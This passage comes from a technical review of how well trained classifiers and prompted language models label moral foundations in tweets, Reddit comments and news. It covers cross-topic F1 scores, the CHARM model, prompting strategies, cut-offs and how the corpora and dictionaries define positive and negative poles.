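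A follow-up study, *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023), trained a model for each topic and measured how much each word contributed to each label by comparing predictions with and without the word. Each score is the number of standard deviations by which a word's contribution exceeded the average. "Equality" contributed heavily to Fairness in both All Lives Matter (21.9) and Black Lives Matter (27.7). But "treason" contributed much more to Betrayal in Black Lives Matter (24.6) than in All Lives Matter (2.6), and "brotherhood" was a stronger sign of Purity in All Lives Matter (26.9) than in Black Lives Matter (8.3).

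The word "brotherhood" seems closer to Loyalty than to Purity, so the model had probably picked up a habit of speech from one group of tweets. Relying on such habits improves classification on the same topic but causes errors on others. The words for Subversion included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, but "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets, which fits a movement that partly approves of defying authority.

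The next table shows F1 scores for models tested on other topics. The rows give the topic on which Liscio and colleagues last trained each model.

| Last trained on | All Lives Matter | Black Lives Matter | Baltimore | Hurricane Sandy | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | – | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.74 | – | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Baltimore | 0.59 | 0.72 | – | 0.53 | 0.11 |
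| Hurricane Sandy | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.52 | – | 0.13 |
| Hate speech | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.37 | – |

These figures are too optimistic for a new topic, because each model had already trained on the other six topics, including the one in the test, before its last round of training. This probably explains how a model last trained on the hurricane topic could reach 0.88 on Black Lives Matter. The scores in the hate-speech column are low largely because moral labels are rare in those tweets.

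Liscio and colleagues also combined the differences in word importance into a single distance between topics. F1 fell as this distance grew (a correlation of −0.79), although the pattern did not hold for Baltimore or hate speech. A researcher could in principle use the distance to choose training data, but calculating it requires a model trained on labelled tweets from both topics, and anyone who has those labels can measure F1 directly.

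### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Performance can drop even more when a classifier is tested on a different kind of text from the kind it was trained on. Preniqi and colleagues built MoralBERT, a set of ten BERT models, one for each pole, from tweets, Reddit comments and Facebook posts about vaccination. When they trained and tested on a mixture of all three, the better version had an average F1 of 0.48. When they trained only on tweets and Reddit comments and tested on the 1,509 Facebook posts, its average F1 fell to 0.24, no better than the 0.25 that GPT-4 scored when prompted without any training.

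The drop is larger after accounting for base rates. Based on the label counts that Preniqi and colleagues give, flagging every text for every label would score about 0.10 on the mixture and about 0.16 on Facebook, so the classifier's lead over this strategy shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08. Part of the loss may be due to the Facebook labels, on which annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.32).

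Mformer performed better on new material. Its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86 on 320 arguments from online debates, between 0.70 and 0.80 on 29,239 everyday "rules of thumb" written by crowd workers, and between 0.65 and 0.75 on 11,375 similar rules based on chatbot replies. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower figures to noisy labels, since only one worker had labelled each everyday rule. In one example that supports their explanation, "It's fun to go swimming on a hot day" was labelled with Authority and Care, but Mformer gave it low scores for every foundation.

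Several teams have tried to make classifiers less dependent on the source of their training texts. In *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022) weight some training texts more heavily than others. Fu and Rizoiu mention a later model, ME2-BERT, which, judging by its title, seems to draw on events and emotions.

Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, use an adversary. Alongside the part that predicts foundations, they train a second classifier to guess which corpus a text came from. They then adjust the encoder so that this guess fails:

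loss = error on foundations − λ × error on guessing the corpus + penalties for distorting the text

If the encoding no longer shows whether a text is a tweet or a news sentence, the model has to rely on features that both share. The penalties are necessary because the encoder could also make the source impossible to guess by discarding all the information in the text. The method needs texts from the new source during training, but they don't need labels, so most researchers could use it.

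Guo and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. Their method raised F1 from ordinary BERT's 0.31 to 0.43 on the Twitter corpus, from 0.49 to 0.61 on tweets about COVID-19, from 0.30 to 0.38 on tweets by members of Congress, and from 0.15 to 0.21 on news. On the Twitter corpus, ordinary BERT did worse than embedding similarity (0.38), which needs no labelled texts. When Preniqi and colleagues added an adversary to MoralBERT, its score on Facebook rose only from 0.22 to 0.24.

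Some of Guo and colleagues' improvement comes from a second change, which increases the training penalty for missing a rare label. Without it, a model trained on the COVID-19 tweets and tested on 370 tweets from Congress found no examples of six of the ten labels. With it, the model found 97 percent of the 31 Purity tweets, but only 13 percent of the tweets it flagged for Purity were correct, so it must have flagged about 230 of the 370. F1 for Purity rose from 0 to 0.22, but flagging all 370 tweets would have scored 0.15. A large gain in F1 can therefore occur just because a model has gone from never using a label to applying it to most texts.

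### CHARM, a larger model with extra signals

In September 2026, Fu and Rizoiu published CHARM, the tool they used for their COVID-19 study. It is built on Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as BERT's smaller version. Retraining all of these parameters would take a lot of computing power, so Fu and Rizoiu keep them fixed and train small added matrices that amount to 0.56 percent of the model. Training takes about an hour on two graphics cards.

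Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns the five foundations from 30 percent of Mformer's training texts plus MFTCXplain, the multilingual tweets in which annotators highlighted the words that justified each label. The second stage freezes this model and uses MFTCXplain alone to train an output for each of the ten poles, with help from three extra signals.

The first signal is the annotators' highlights, or rationales. CHARM learns to predict which words people would highlight, then gives those words more weight when it summarises the text. This changes which words the model relies on. Deleting the words CHARM picked out lowered its confidence in the correct label by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.04 for a version trained without highlights.

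The cooperation signal comes from Morality-as-Cooperation, the rival theory with seven domains. A dictionary scores each text by counting words related to family, property, heroism and so on. CHARM takes these scores as one of its inputs and learns how much weight to give each domain when predicting each of the ten labels. Fu and Rizoiu used a dictionary because they knew of no public corpus in which people had labelled the seven domains.

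Finally, CHARM estimates the probability that a text is hate speech and uses it to rescale the numbers that represent the text. This is meant to help the classifier distinguish each foundation's virtue from its vice, since an insult and a plea may use the same moral vocabulary.

The table compares CHARM with Mformer on the five foundations. The last four rows are kinds of text on which neither model had trained.

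| Test texts | CHARM F1 | Mformer F1 | CHARM AUC | Mformer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reddit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| News | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| MFTCXplain | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Debate arguments | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Everyday rules | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Chatbot rules | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Vignettes | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

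Fu and Rizoiu's abstract gives the largest gain in AUC on familiar sources as 15.3 percent, but their introduction gives it as 29.5 percent. The smaller figure matches the news row (0.83/0.72) and the larger one matches MFTCXplain (0.79/0.61). The news result is more impressive because CHARM did much better than Mformer on the same labels, which shows that noisy labels were not the only thing limiting Mformer. The MFTCXplain comparison favours CHARM because CHARM had trained on that corpus and Mformer had not, and because many of the corpus's tweets aren't in English.

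The lead on vignettes may also be smaller than it looks. Fu and Rizoiu took Mformer's AUC of 0.81 from Chen and colleagues, but the figures Nguyen and colleagues report for the separate foundations average at least 0.85.

CHARM scores lower than Mformer on the Twitter corpus, mainly because of Authority. Fu and Rizoiu's tests suggest that the multilingual tweets from MFTCXplain in CHARM's training data are responsible. When they left MFTCXplain out, F1 on the Twitter corpus rose to 0.77, level with Mformer, and F1 on news rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Including the multilingual tweets improves results on Reddit, vignettes and both sets of rules, but worsens them on ordinary tweets and news. Someone who only needs scores for the five foundations in English tweets has little reason to prefer CHARM.

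### Which parts of CHARM matter

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes. The table gives the F1 scores from Fu and Rizoiu's ablations. (The full model's Reddit score is 0.69 here and 0.72 in their main results, a difference they don't explain.)

| Version | Twitter | Reddit | News | Arguments | Everyday rules | Chatbot rules | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
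| Full CHARM | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| No rationales | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| No cooperation signal | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| No hate-speech signal | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| None of the three | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

By this measure the cooperation signal matters most, but the AUC results are mixed. Without the signal, AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.73 on news and from 0.89 to 0.82 on vignettes, but rises from 0.77 to 0.79 on the everyday rules and from 0.73 to 0.75 on the chatbot rules. Fu and Rizoiu write that removing the signal hurts these two rule sets most, but their own AUC table contradicts this. Removing the hate-speech signal similarly lowers F1 on the Twitter corpus from 0.72 to 0.64, while AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.88. When F1 falls and AUC doesn't,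 a better cut-off might recover much of the lost F1.

Small differences in the table mean little because F1 varied with a standard deviation of 0.079 when Fu and Rizoiu repeated the test on different splits of the 320 arguments. The drop from 0.54 to 0.53 is noise, and even the drop to 0.43 is not conclusive. The case for the cooperation signal is that it helps in several places.

A dictionary of family and property words could help a classifier simply by supplying extra vocabulary, so this result does not support Morality-as-Cooperation over Moral Foundations Theory. To test what Morality-as-Cooperation itself contributes, Fu and Rizoiu would have to replace its seven scores with seven from an unrelated dictionary.

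### Setting a cut-off and checking a sample

A cut-off of 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for Mformer on texts like its training data, because its scores on those texts are close to true probabilities. This is less true of high Authority and Purity scores. The same cut-off is a poor default for models such as MoralBERT, whose training gives rare labels extra weight and so tends to raise their scores.

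Nguyen and colleagues often flag the top 20 percent of scores instead. On their test set, this gives Care a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.48, and Purity a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.54. Flagging the top 40 percent raises recall to 0.74 for Care and 0.79 for Purity, but precision for Purity falls to 0.41.

A percentage cut-off can't measure how common a foundation is, because the user chooses in advance what share of texts to flag. A rule that flags the top 20 percent for Purity will flag 20 percent of any collection, whether of sermons or football reports. The rule only works for comparisons within one collection, such as whether posts about marriage are flagged for Loyalty more often than posts about money.

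The best way to protect a base-rate estimate from classifier error is to read some of the texts. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 posts for Purity. A researcher reads 100 random flagged posts and finds Purity in 60, then reads 200 random unflagged posts and finds it in 4. This suggests about 600 true cases among the flagged posts and 180 among the other 9,000 (2 percent), so the base rate is about 7.8 percent rather than the classifier's 10 percent. Precision is 0.60 and recall is 600/780, or 0.77. The count for the unflagged posts is less certain, since chance could easily have made it 2 or 8 instead of 4, so extra reading time should go to those posts.

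At least two people should label each post without seeing the classifier's answers, and the sample should contain enough examples of each label. In Fu and Rizoiu's hand check of 100 COVID-19 tweets, a majority of annotators found Care in 29 tweets, but Purity in only 5 and Fairness in only 2. CHARM's AUC for Purity was 1.00, which means only that it ranked those five tweets above the other 95.

If the classifier does badly on the check, the researcher can use half of the hand-labelled texts to choose a new cut-off for each label and the other half to test it. A new cut-off helps when the classifier ranks the texts well but flags too many or too few. If the ranking is poor, no cut-off will fix it, and the hand-labelled texts are more useful as training data.

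## Prompting a language model to label texts

A prompted model needs no labelled texts for training. Hand-labelled texts are still necessary for checking the result, but a few hundred may do.

### The choices in a prompt

Chen and colleagues compared the main ways of writing such a prompt, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The simplest prompt covers one foundation and has the model answer 1 or 0, so each text takes five requests. Their alternative lists all five foundations in a single request, and the model fills in a 1 or 0 beside each. They also tried adding definitions, labelled examples, words from the moral dictionaries, and an instruction to give reasons before the labels.

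Asking for all the labels at once made the biggest difference. Chen and colleagues report that it raised F1 on the Reddit corpus from 0.21 to 0.43 for Authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for Purity. However, the lower figures seem to come from an earlier study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4 about one foundation at a time, so both the model and the prompt differ. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.17 for Authority and 0.26 for Purity with the one-at-a-time prompt, so on the same model the new prompt more than doubled F1 for Authority but raised it by only about half for Purity.

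The better approach may depend on the model. The Reddit corpus's creators tried both with two open models of about 8 billion parameters, counting Equality and Proportionality as separate foundations. Ministral did better on five of the six foundations when it labelled them all together, and its F1 for Care rose from 0.24 to 0.41. Llama 3 did worse on five of the six, and its F1 for Care fell from 0.40 to 0.28. It is worth trying both prompts on a labelled sample before choosing one.

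None of Chen and colleagues' additions brought a significant gain. Instructions may still be useful, though, because the definitions they tested came from another project and not from the manuals the annotators had used. That project's definition of Purity includes protecting the environment from pollution, while the Twitter manual's examples are the body and relics. Some of the labelled examples are also debatable, such as one that marks a comment for Purity because it mentions whether a French party's voters are "evil". A fairer test would give the model the annotators' own manual.

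Definitions did seem to help with less familiar categories. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label texts for the seven domains of Morality-as-Cooperation, the prompt with definitions got the best F1 on four of them. The model's training data probably included much more about Moral Foundations Theory than about Morality-as-Cooperation.

### Why asking for all five labels helps

Chen and colleagues suspected that the model uses its answer about one foundation to help decide the others. They tested this with a classifier chain, a standard technique that predicts labels in sequence, taking the other labels into account. They still asked about one foundation at a time, but told the model which of the other four it had found in the text with the all-at-once prompt. The table shows F1 on the Reddit corpus, averaged over three orders of the labels.

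| Foundation | One at a time | One at a time, given the other four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Purity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The other labels clearly help, bringing F1 to about the level of the all-at-once prompt, but it is less clear that they help because the foundations occur together. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of labels is associated in the three large corpora and got values between 0.12 and 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Associations this weak could hardly explain the rise in Authority's F1 from 0.17 to 0.47.

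The labels may instead indicate how strict the model should be, or simply that the text has some moral content. The all-at-once prompt also describes every text as "morality-related", which the one-at-a-time prompt doesn't. Giving the model random labels for the other four foundations would help separate these explanations.

### Getting a graded score

A 1 or a 0 is enough to calculate F1, but AUC and adjustable cut-offs need a graded score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that for Purity the logarithms of these probabilities are −0.36 for "1" and −1.20 for "0". The probabilities are then about 0.70 and 0.30, and the score is the first as a share of both:

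score = e^−0.36 / (e^−0.36 + e^−1.20) ≈ 0.70

Chen and colleagues look for both answers among the 20 likeliest tokens. If only "1" is there, the score is 1, and if only "0" is there, the score is 0. (Their worked example gives a score of 1 in the second case, but their formula gives 0.)

These scores depend on what the model has already written. In an all-at-once reply, Purity comes last, so its score is influenced by the four answers before it. Written reasons have a stronger effect. After writing that a text has nothing to do with Loyalty, a model will put almost all its probability on "0", so the scores of such texts barely differ and the texts are hard to rank. This may partly explain why the prompt that asked for reasons had a significantly lower AUC than the others. *Beyond Human Judgment* tested a step-by-step prompt with other models and found no significant difference.

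Many services don't provide usable probabilities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests five models on moral choices, leaves out Anthropic's Claude for this reason and runs the others without reasoning. DeepSeek's service gave Chen and colleagues the same meaningless value for every token. A researcher can instead turn up the model's randomness setting, ask the same question ten times and use the share of "1" answers, but this costs ten times as much.

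### Prompted models against trained ones

Published comparisons seem to contradict one another. The Reddit corpus's creators found that their prompted models performed far worse than a trained BERT. The best prompted F1 was 0.44 for Care and 0.21 for Purity, compared with BERT's 0.62 and 0.51. Skórski and Landowska tested stronger prompted models and also found that trained models did better. However, Chen and colleagues found that a prompted GPT-4o-mini outperformed the trained classifier Mformer on new kinds of text.

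The choice of prompted model explains part of the conflict. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Reddit, an 8-billion-parameter Llama had an average AUC of 0.68 across the foundations, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reached only 0.69, so size alone doesn't account for the gap. Chen and colleagues think that how well a model has been trained to follow instructions matters more. The two small open models that the Reddit corpus's creators prompted were therefore probably weak at this task. But the choice of model can't explain Skórski and Landowska's result, because they prompted GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

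The test data matter more. Skórski and Landowska trained DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, and tested it on both its training corpus and the other corpus. The table gives F1 averaged over the five foundations.

| Method | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same corpus | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the other corpus | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 |
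| Claude Sonnet 3.7, improved prompt | 0.59 | 0.46 |

DeBERTa loses most of its lead when it labels an unfamiliar kind of text, and on Twitter the improved prompt does equally well. The reported scores may overstate even the remaining lead. DeBERTa's reported recall and share of missed texts would add up to 1 if both used the same cut-off, but they don't. Its F1 scores may therefore come from a cut-off chosen to suit it, an advantage the prompted models didn't have.

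Fu and Rizoiu provide the widest direct comparison, with nine datasets. The next table gives the scores for Chen and colleagues' all-at-once prompt, followed by its lead over Mformer and over CHARM. A negative lead means the trained model did better.

| Test texts | Prompt F1 | Lead over Mformer | Lead over CHARM | Prompt AUC | Lead over Mformer | Lead over CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.57 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.77 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
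| Reddit | 0.48 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| News | 0.37 | −0.16 | −0.18 | 0.68 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| MFTCXplain | 0.52 | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.75 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Debate arguments | 0.49 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Everyday rules | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot rules | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Vignettes | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
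| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.36 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.78 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

Mformer and CHARM, the two trained models, perform much better than the prompted model on the first three datasets, which their training texts came from. On the last five, which neither was trained on, the prompted model performs better than Mformer in almost every comparison and about as well as CHARM.

The cleanest test compares training and prompting on the same language model. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 labelled texts from the three large corpora, then compared it with the untrained, prompted version on four new kinds of text. Training lowered the average AUC on all four, for example from 0.76 to 0.73 on the everyday rules. With only 50 or 300 training texts, results for Loyalty and Purity were often worse than with no training. Training apparently made the model pick up patterns specific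 to those corpora and lose some of its earlier ability.

A researcher with thousands of labelled texts of the right kind should therefore train a classifier, and one without them should start with a prompt. But the vignettes probably make prompting look more accurate than it would be on real posts. Psychologists wrote each one to show a violation of a single foundation, and published them in 2015, so language models may have seen them during training. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a related experiment from 2025 in which models generally did better than non-experts on standard ethical vignettes, but several did worse than people when the morally relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details, as they often are in real posts.

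### When the reference labels change

Skórski and Landowska's two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether prompted models miss moral content. In the first, they counted a label as true if any annotator had given it, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70 percent of the Purity comments and 54 percent of the Loyalty comments on Reddit. In the second, *Beyond Human Judgment*, they estimated the true labels with a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable annotators. Sonnet 4 then missed 8 percent of the Purity comments and 9 percent of the Loyalty comments.

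The second study concludes that prompted models typically rank in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19 percent of the true labels on average, compared with 53 percent for the human annotators, but raised more false alarms (16 percent against 10). However, the statistical model treated the language model as one more annotator, so the language model's answers helped determine the labels used to judge it. This could affect the results substantially, because each text had only a few human votes. The ranking for Reddit also includes only six people.

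The study also presents texts in which Claude found moral content that every annotator had missed. In one, a commenter complains that a therapist revealed something to a friend. Claude marked all five foundations, including Purity because the comment "treats therapeutic confidentiality as sacred/inviolable". An independent expert agreed with the models in most of the cases checked. But a fluent model can justify almost any label, and a persuasive justification may not be a good reason to count the comment as Purity.

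### Tests of current models

No one seems to have published a test of the leading models of late 2026 on any of these corpora. Fu and Rizoiu's comparison appeared in September 2026, but its prompted models were already old. The newest labelling model in these studies is GPT-5 mini, which *Beyond Human Judgment* tested only on news. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on texts with and without the label) ranged from 62 to 78 percent across the foundations. GPT-5 mini did worse than Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on every foundation.

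Current models are far more capable and can probably follow a long coding manual more closely. That may or may not raise F1, because the annotators often disagreed. With the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 did no better on Reddit than Sonnet 3.7 (average F1 of 0.46 against 0.47). The old results are a poor guide to how well a current model will do, so researchers have to test the model they use on a hand-labelled sample.

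### Whether the model's own leanings matter

Language models' own answers to moral questions favor some foundations over others. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) had models judge 116 vignettes that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models gave more weight to Care and Fairness than the Americans did, and less to Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Each company's larger models were further from the human answers than its smaller ones.

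A model with this tilt might also miss the binding foundations when it labels other people's writing. The errors in Skórski and Landowska's first study are consistent with this. With the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found 75 percent of the Care tweets and 68 percent of the Fairness tweets, but only 42 percent for Authority, 35 percent for Purity and 32 percent for Loyalty. However, the binding labels are also rarer and may be harder to recognise. Better instructions also raised the share of Loyalty tweets that Sonnet 3.7 found from 29 to 56 percent, which would be surprising if the model's values were the reason it missed them.

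Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the foundations inside 14 open models. For each foundation, they averaged a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) over vignettes about that foundation, then subtracted the average for contrasting vignettes. The difference is a direction that represents the foundation. They then measured how far Reddit comments pointed in each direction. All five directions separated labelled comments from others to some extent, even in models trained only to predict text.

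The further training that turns such a model into an assistant made the direction for Care work better in a small Llama model and made all five directions work worse in a small Qwen model. Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added.

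*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses a related method, training a simple classifier on the activations at each of 16 layers to tell sentences about a foundation from matched neutral ones. Both methods show how a model represents moral language, but not whether its values affect its labels. Yu and colleagues' technique could test that directly. If pushing a model towards Purity made it endorse chastity more strongly but didn't change its labels for other people's tweets, its leanings would matter little for this task.

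A model's questionnaire answers may not predict well what it does elsewhere, so *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares 17 models' scores on a morality test with the advice they give on dilemmas. A researcher who uses a model to label texts can check its labelling errors directly. A comparison between liberals' and conservatives' posts may still be sound if the model misses Loyalty equally often in both, but it will be biased if the model misses Loyalty more often in one group's posts.

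### Cost, version changes and repeatability

Prompting a small model is cheap. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures, sending GPT-4o-mini 1,000 tweets with the all-at-once prompt costs about 7 cents, so a million tweets would cost roughly $70, plus a charge for the answers. They report the 7 cents as the cost per 1,000 tokens, but at their listed price of 15 cents per million tokens, it only makes sense as the cost per 1,000 texts. Fu and Rizoiu repeat this error when they argue that their own model is cheaper to run, and it makes prompting look over 400 times as expensive as it is. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, or about $1,400 for the million tweets.

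*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) likewise reports that several top models can label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. The best cheap models matched 97 to 99 percent of its reference labels. However, the models sorted posts about academic research into categories such as praise and sarcasm, and the paper kept only reference labels on which three leading models had agreed, so the result provides little evidence of how well models label moral foundations.

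Repeating a run soon afterwards gives nearly the same results. With the randomness setting at zero, the AUC for each foundation varied by at most 0.01 across five runs of Chen and colleagues' prompt. Small changes to the prompt's wording also changed the AUC by at most 0.01.

A new version of the model can change the results much more. With the improved prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found 56 percent of the Loyalty tweets and wrongly flagged 27 percent of the others. Sonnet 4 found 39 percent and wrongly flagged 16 percent. If 31 percent of tweets express Loyalty, as in the Twitter corpus, Sonnet 3.7 would flag about 36 percent of all tweets and Sonnet 4 about 23 percent. A study that switched models halfway through a decade of tweets would therefore report a large drop in Loyalty even if the true share had stayed the same. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues,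 2026) raises the same concern about models' own moral profiles, which need to be stable over time for people who rely on the models' advice.

Researchers should label all the texts in a study with one version of the model and publish its exact name, the prompt, the settings and every answer. Companies withdraw old models, so it may be impossible to repeat the run later. An open model avoids this because anyone can keep a copy. DeepSeek-V3 is open and did about as well as GPT-4o-mini in several of Chen and colleagues' tests, but it is too large for most researchers to run themselves.

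Some texts may get no label. In additional experiments for *Beyond Human Judgment*, Microsoft's Azure service rejected about 10 percent of the tweets because of abusive or sexual language. Leaving such texts out would remove some of the angriest moral language from the sample, so researchers should report how many texts were rejected and have people label them.

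## Scoring the positive and the negative pole

A text that concerns Authority can be labeled either Authority or Subversion. The corpora and dictionaries that separate the two poles define polarity differently, so the same sentence can be positive under one definition and negative under another, even when both are applied correctly.

### What makes a text positive or negative

In the Twitter corpus, Hoover and colleagues define the positive pole as a prescriptive concern (what people ought to do) and the negative pole as a prohibitive one (what they must not do). Taken strictly, this definition makes the pole depend on how the writer phrases a demand. "Be loyal to your country" is positive and "Never betray your country" is negative, although almost anyone who accepts one will accept the other. Under the looser written instructions, annotators put a P beside a virtue and an N beside a vice.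 The instructions also list some typical words, so some annotators may have chosen the pole by vocabulary.

For the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues define polarity as praise or blame. A text is positive if it praises someone for moral behaviour, speaks well of a moral value or calls for moral action. It is negative if it criticises immoral behaviour or condemns an immoral value. Annotators used the distinction only to help find the right foundation and did not record it, so the corpus has no pole labels for training a classifier.

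The original Moral Foundations Dictionary and MFD 2.0 have one list of virtue words and one list of vice words for each foundation, so each word's polarity is fixed in advance. A word from the vice list adds to the vice score however the writer uses it.

The eMFD, the dictionary built from highlighted news passages, uses emotional tone. A sentiment program called VADER rated each highlighted passage from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). A word's tone for a foundation is the average rating of the passages in which workers highlighted it for that foundation, and a new text's tone is the average over its matched words. If "punished" had a Care tone of −0.4 and "kindness" had one of +0.6 (invented figures), "She was punished for her kindness" would score a nearly neutral +0.1. This score reflects how American news articles used the two words in the winter of 2016–17, not the tone of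 the sentence.

Tone is a poor measure of moral pole. "Firefighters died saving two children" has a sad tone but expresses admiration for people who protected others. Many moral words also have no clear tone. A second version of the eMFD, made for use in experiments, assigns each word to a single foundation and uses the word's sentiment to set its pole. This version leaves out words with neutral sentiment and keeps only 689 of the 3,270 words.

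### The same sentences under each definition

The table applies the four definitions to three invented sentences and to the tweet about America's "Parenting Problem". The word-list column assumes a list with "betray" as a vice and "kindness", "obedience", "obey" and "law" as virtues. The eMFD column is a guess based on how newspapers probably use the words.

| Text | Promote or forbid (Twitter) | Praise or blame (Reddit) | Word lists | Tone (eMFD) |
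|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never betray your country" | Betrayal | Negative, or positive as a call for loyalty | Betrayal | Probably negative |
| "She was punished for her kindness" | Cheating, perhaps Care | Blame for the punishers, praise for her | Care | Mixed |
| "Obedience is for cowards" | Neither pole fits | Negative | Authority | Unclear |
| The parenting tweet | Authority | Positive demand, blame for parents | Authority | Unclear |

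"Never betray your country" comes closest to a unanimous label, which is Betrayal. A researcher who counted Betrayal labels as a sign of disloyalty would wrongly conclude that the writer, a patriot, is disloyal.

A reader sees a complaint about injustice in the sentence about kindness, but the word list returns only Care because it contains no word for the injustice. The Reddit definition handles this sentence best because it allows the writer to blame one person and praise another. However, it does not produce a single pole for this sentence or for the parenting tweet, whose author demands obedience and blames parents for the lack of it.

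The scoring methods disagree most about "Obedience is for cowards." A word list scores it as a virtue because it contains "obedience", while under the Reddit definition it is negative because the writer looks down on people who obey. It fits neither pole of the Twitter definition, since the writer neither promotes obedience nor forbids defiance. An annotator would probably still choose Subversion, because Hoover and colleagues give that label to a lyric in praise of anarchy.

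### Negation, quotation, condemnation and rejection

Some of the best examples of polarity errors come from the texts that scored highest on Mformer, the classifier Nguyen and colleagues built for the five foundations. Mformer itself avoids these errors because it does not have to choose a pole.

Its top Reddit comment for Loyalty begins "It's never unpatriotic to criticize the POTUS". A program that counts "unpatriotic" as a vice word would score this as Betrayal, although the writer is denying any betrayal. A program that also reversed the pole after "never" would score it as Loyalty, which isn't quite right either, because the comment defends criticism of a president and does not urge anyone to be more patriotic.

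A text that quotes someone can express a moral view that its writer may not hold. One of Mformer's top Authority sentences comes from a news report about a speaker who urged a private audience to practise nonviolent civil disobedience. The speaker favours disobedience, but the reporter has expressed no view. Trager and colleagues count quote tweets, like retweets, as endorsements, which is risky because people often quote a message to attack it. Fu and Rizoiu used only retweets in their study of endorsement for this reason.

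A text can get the same label whether its writer condemns a vice or commits one. The comment "Our politicians are openly encouraging rioters to harm and even kill police now", another of Mformer's top Authority texts, condemns defiance of the police. A rioter who boasted about attacking an officer would use much the same vocabulary and could get the same labels, Subversion and Harm.

Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, widen the negative pole further by defining Harm to include expressing cruelty as well as objecting to it. They label 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments on politicians' posts. One reads, in translation, "Celebrating the death of millions of Jews? Stupid, disgusting." The annotators marked the question as Subversion, "disgusting" as Degradation and "stupid" as Harm. The question describes conduct that the commenter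 condemns, whereas "stupid" is presumably Harm because it is an insult. A researcher could not tell from the labels alone that the commenter was objecting to the celebration of a genocide.

Rejecting a foundation is the hardest case because the usual pairing of conduct and approval breaks down. A writer can describe conduct that respects authority or defies it, and can approve or disapprove of either:

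| | Writer approves | Writer disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct respects authority | "Obey the law" | "Obedience is for cowards" |
| Conduct defies authority | "Long live anarchy" | "Lock up the rioters" |

The labels Authority and Subversion work well if writers always approve of respect and disapprove of defiance. Someone who rejects the foundation does neither, and two labels cannot separate the four cases of approving or disapproving of respect and approving or disapproving of defiance. A single text can also combine these cases. Mformer's top Authority tweet comes from someone who supports "civil disobedience and logic driven protest" but opposes violence and mayhem, and so approves of one kind of defiance and condemns another.

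### Three reasons to drop polarity

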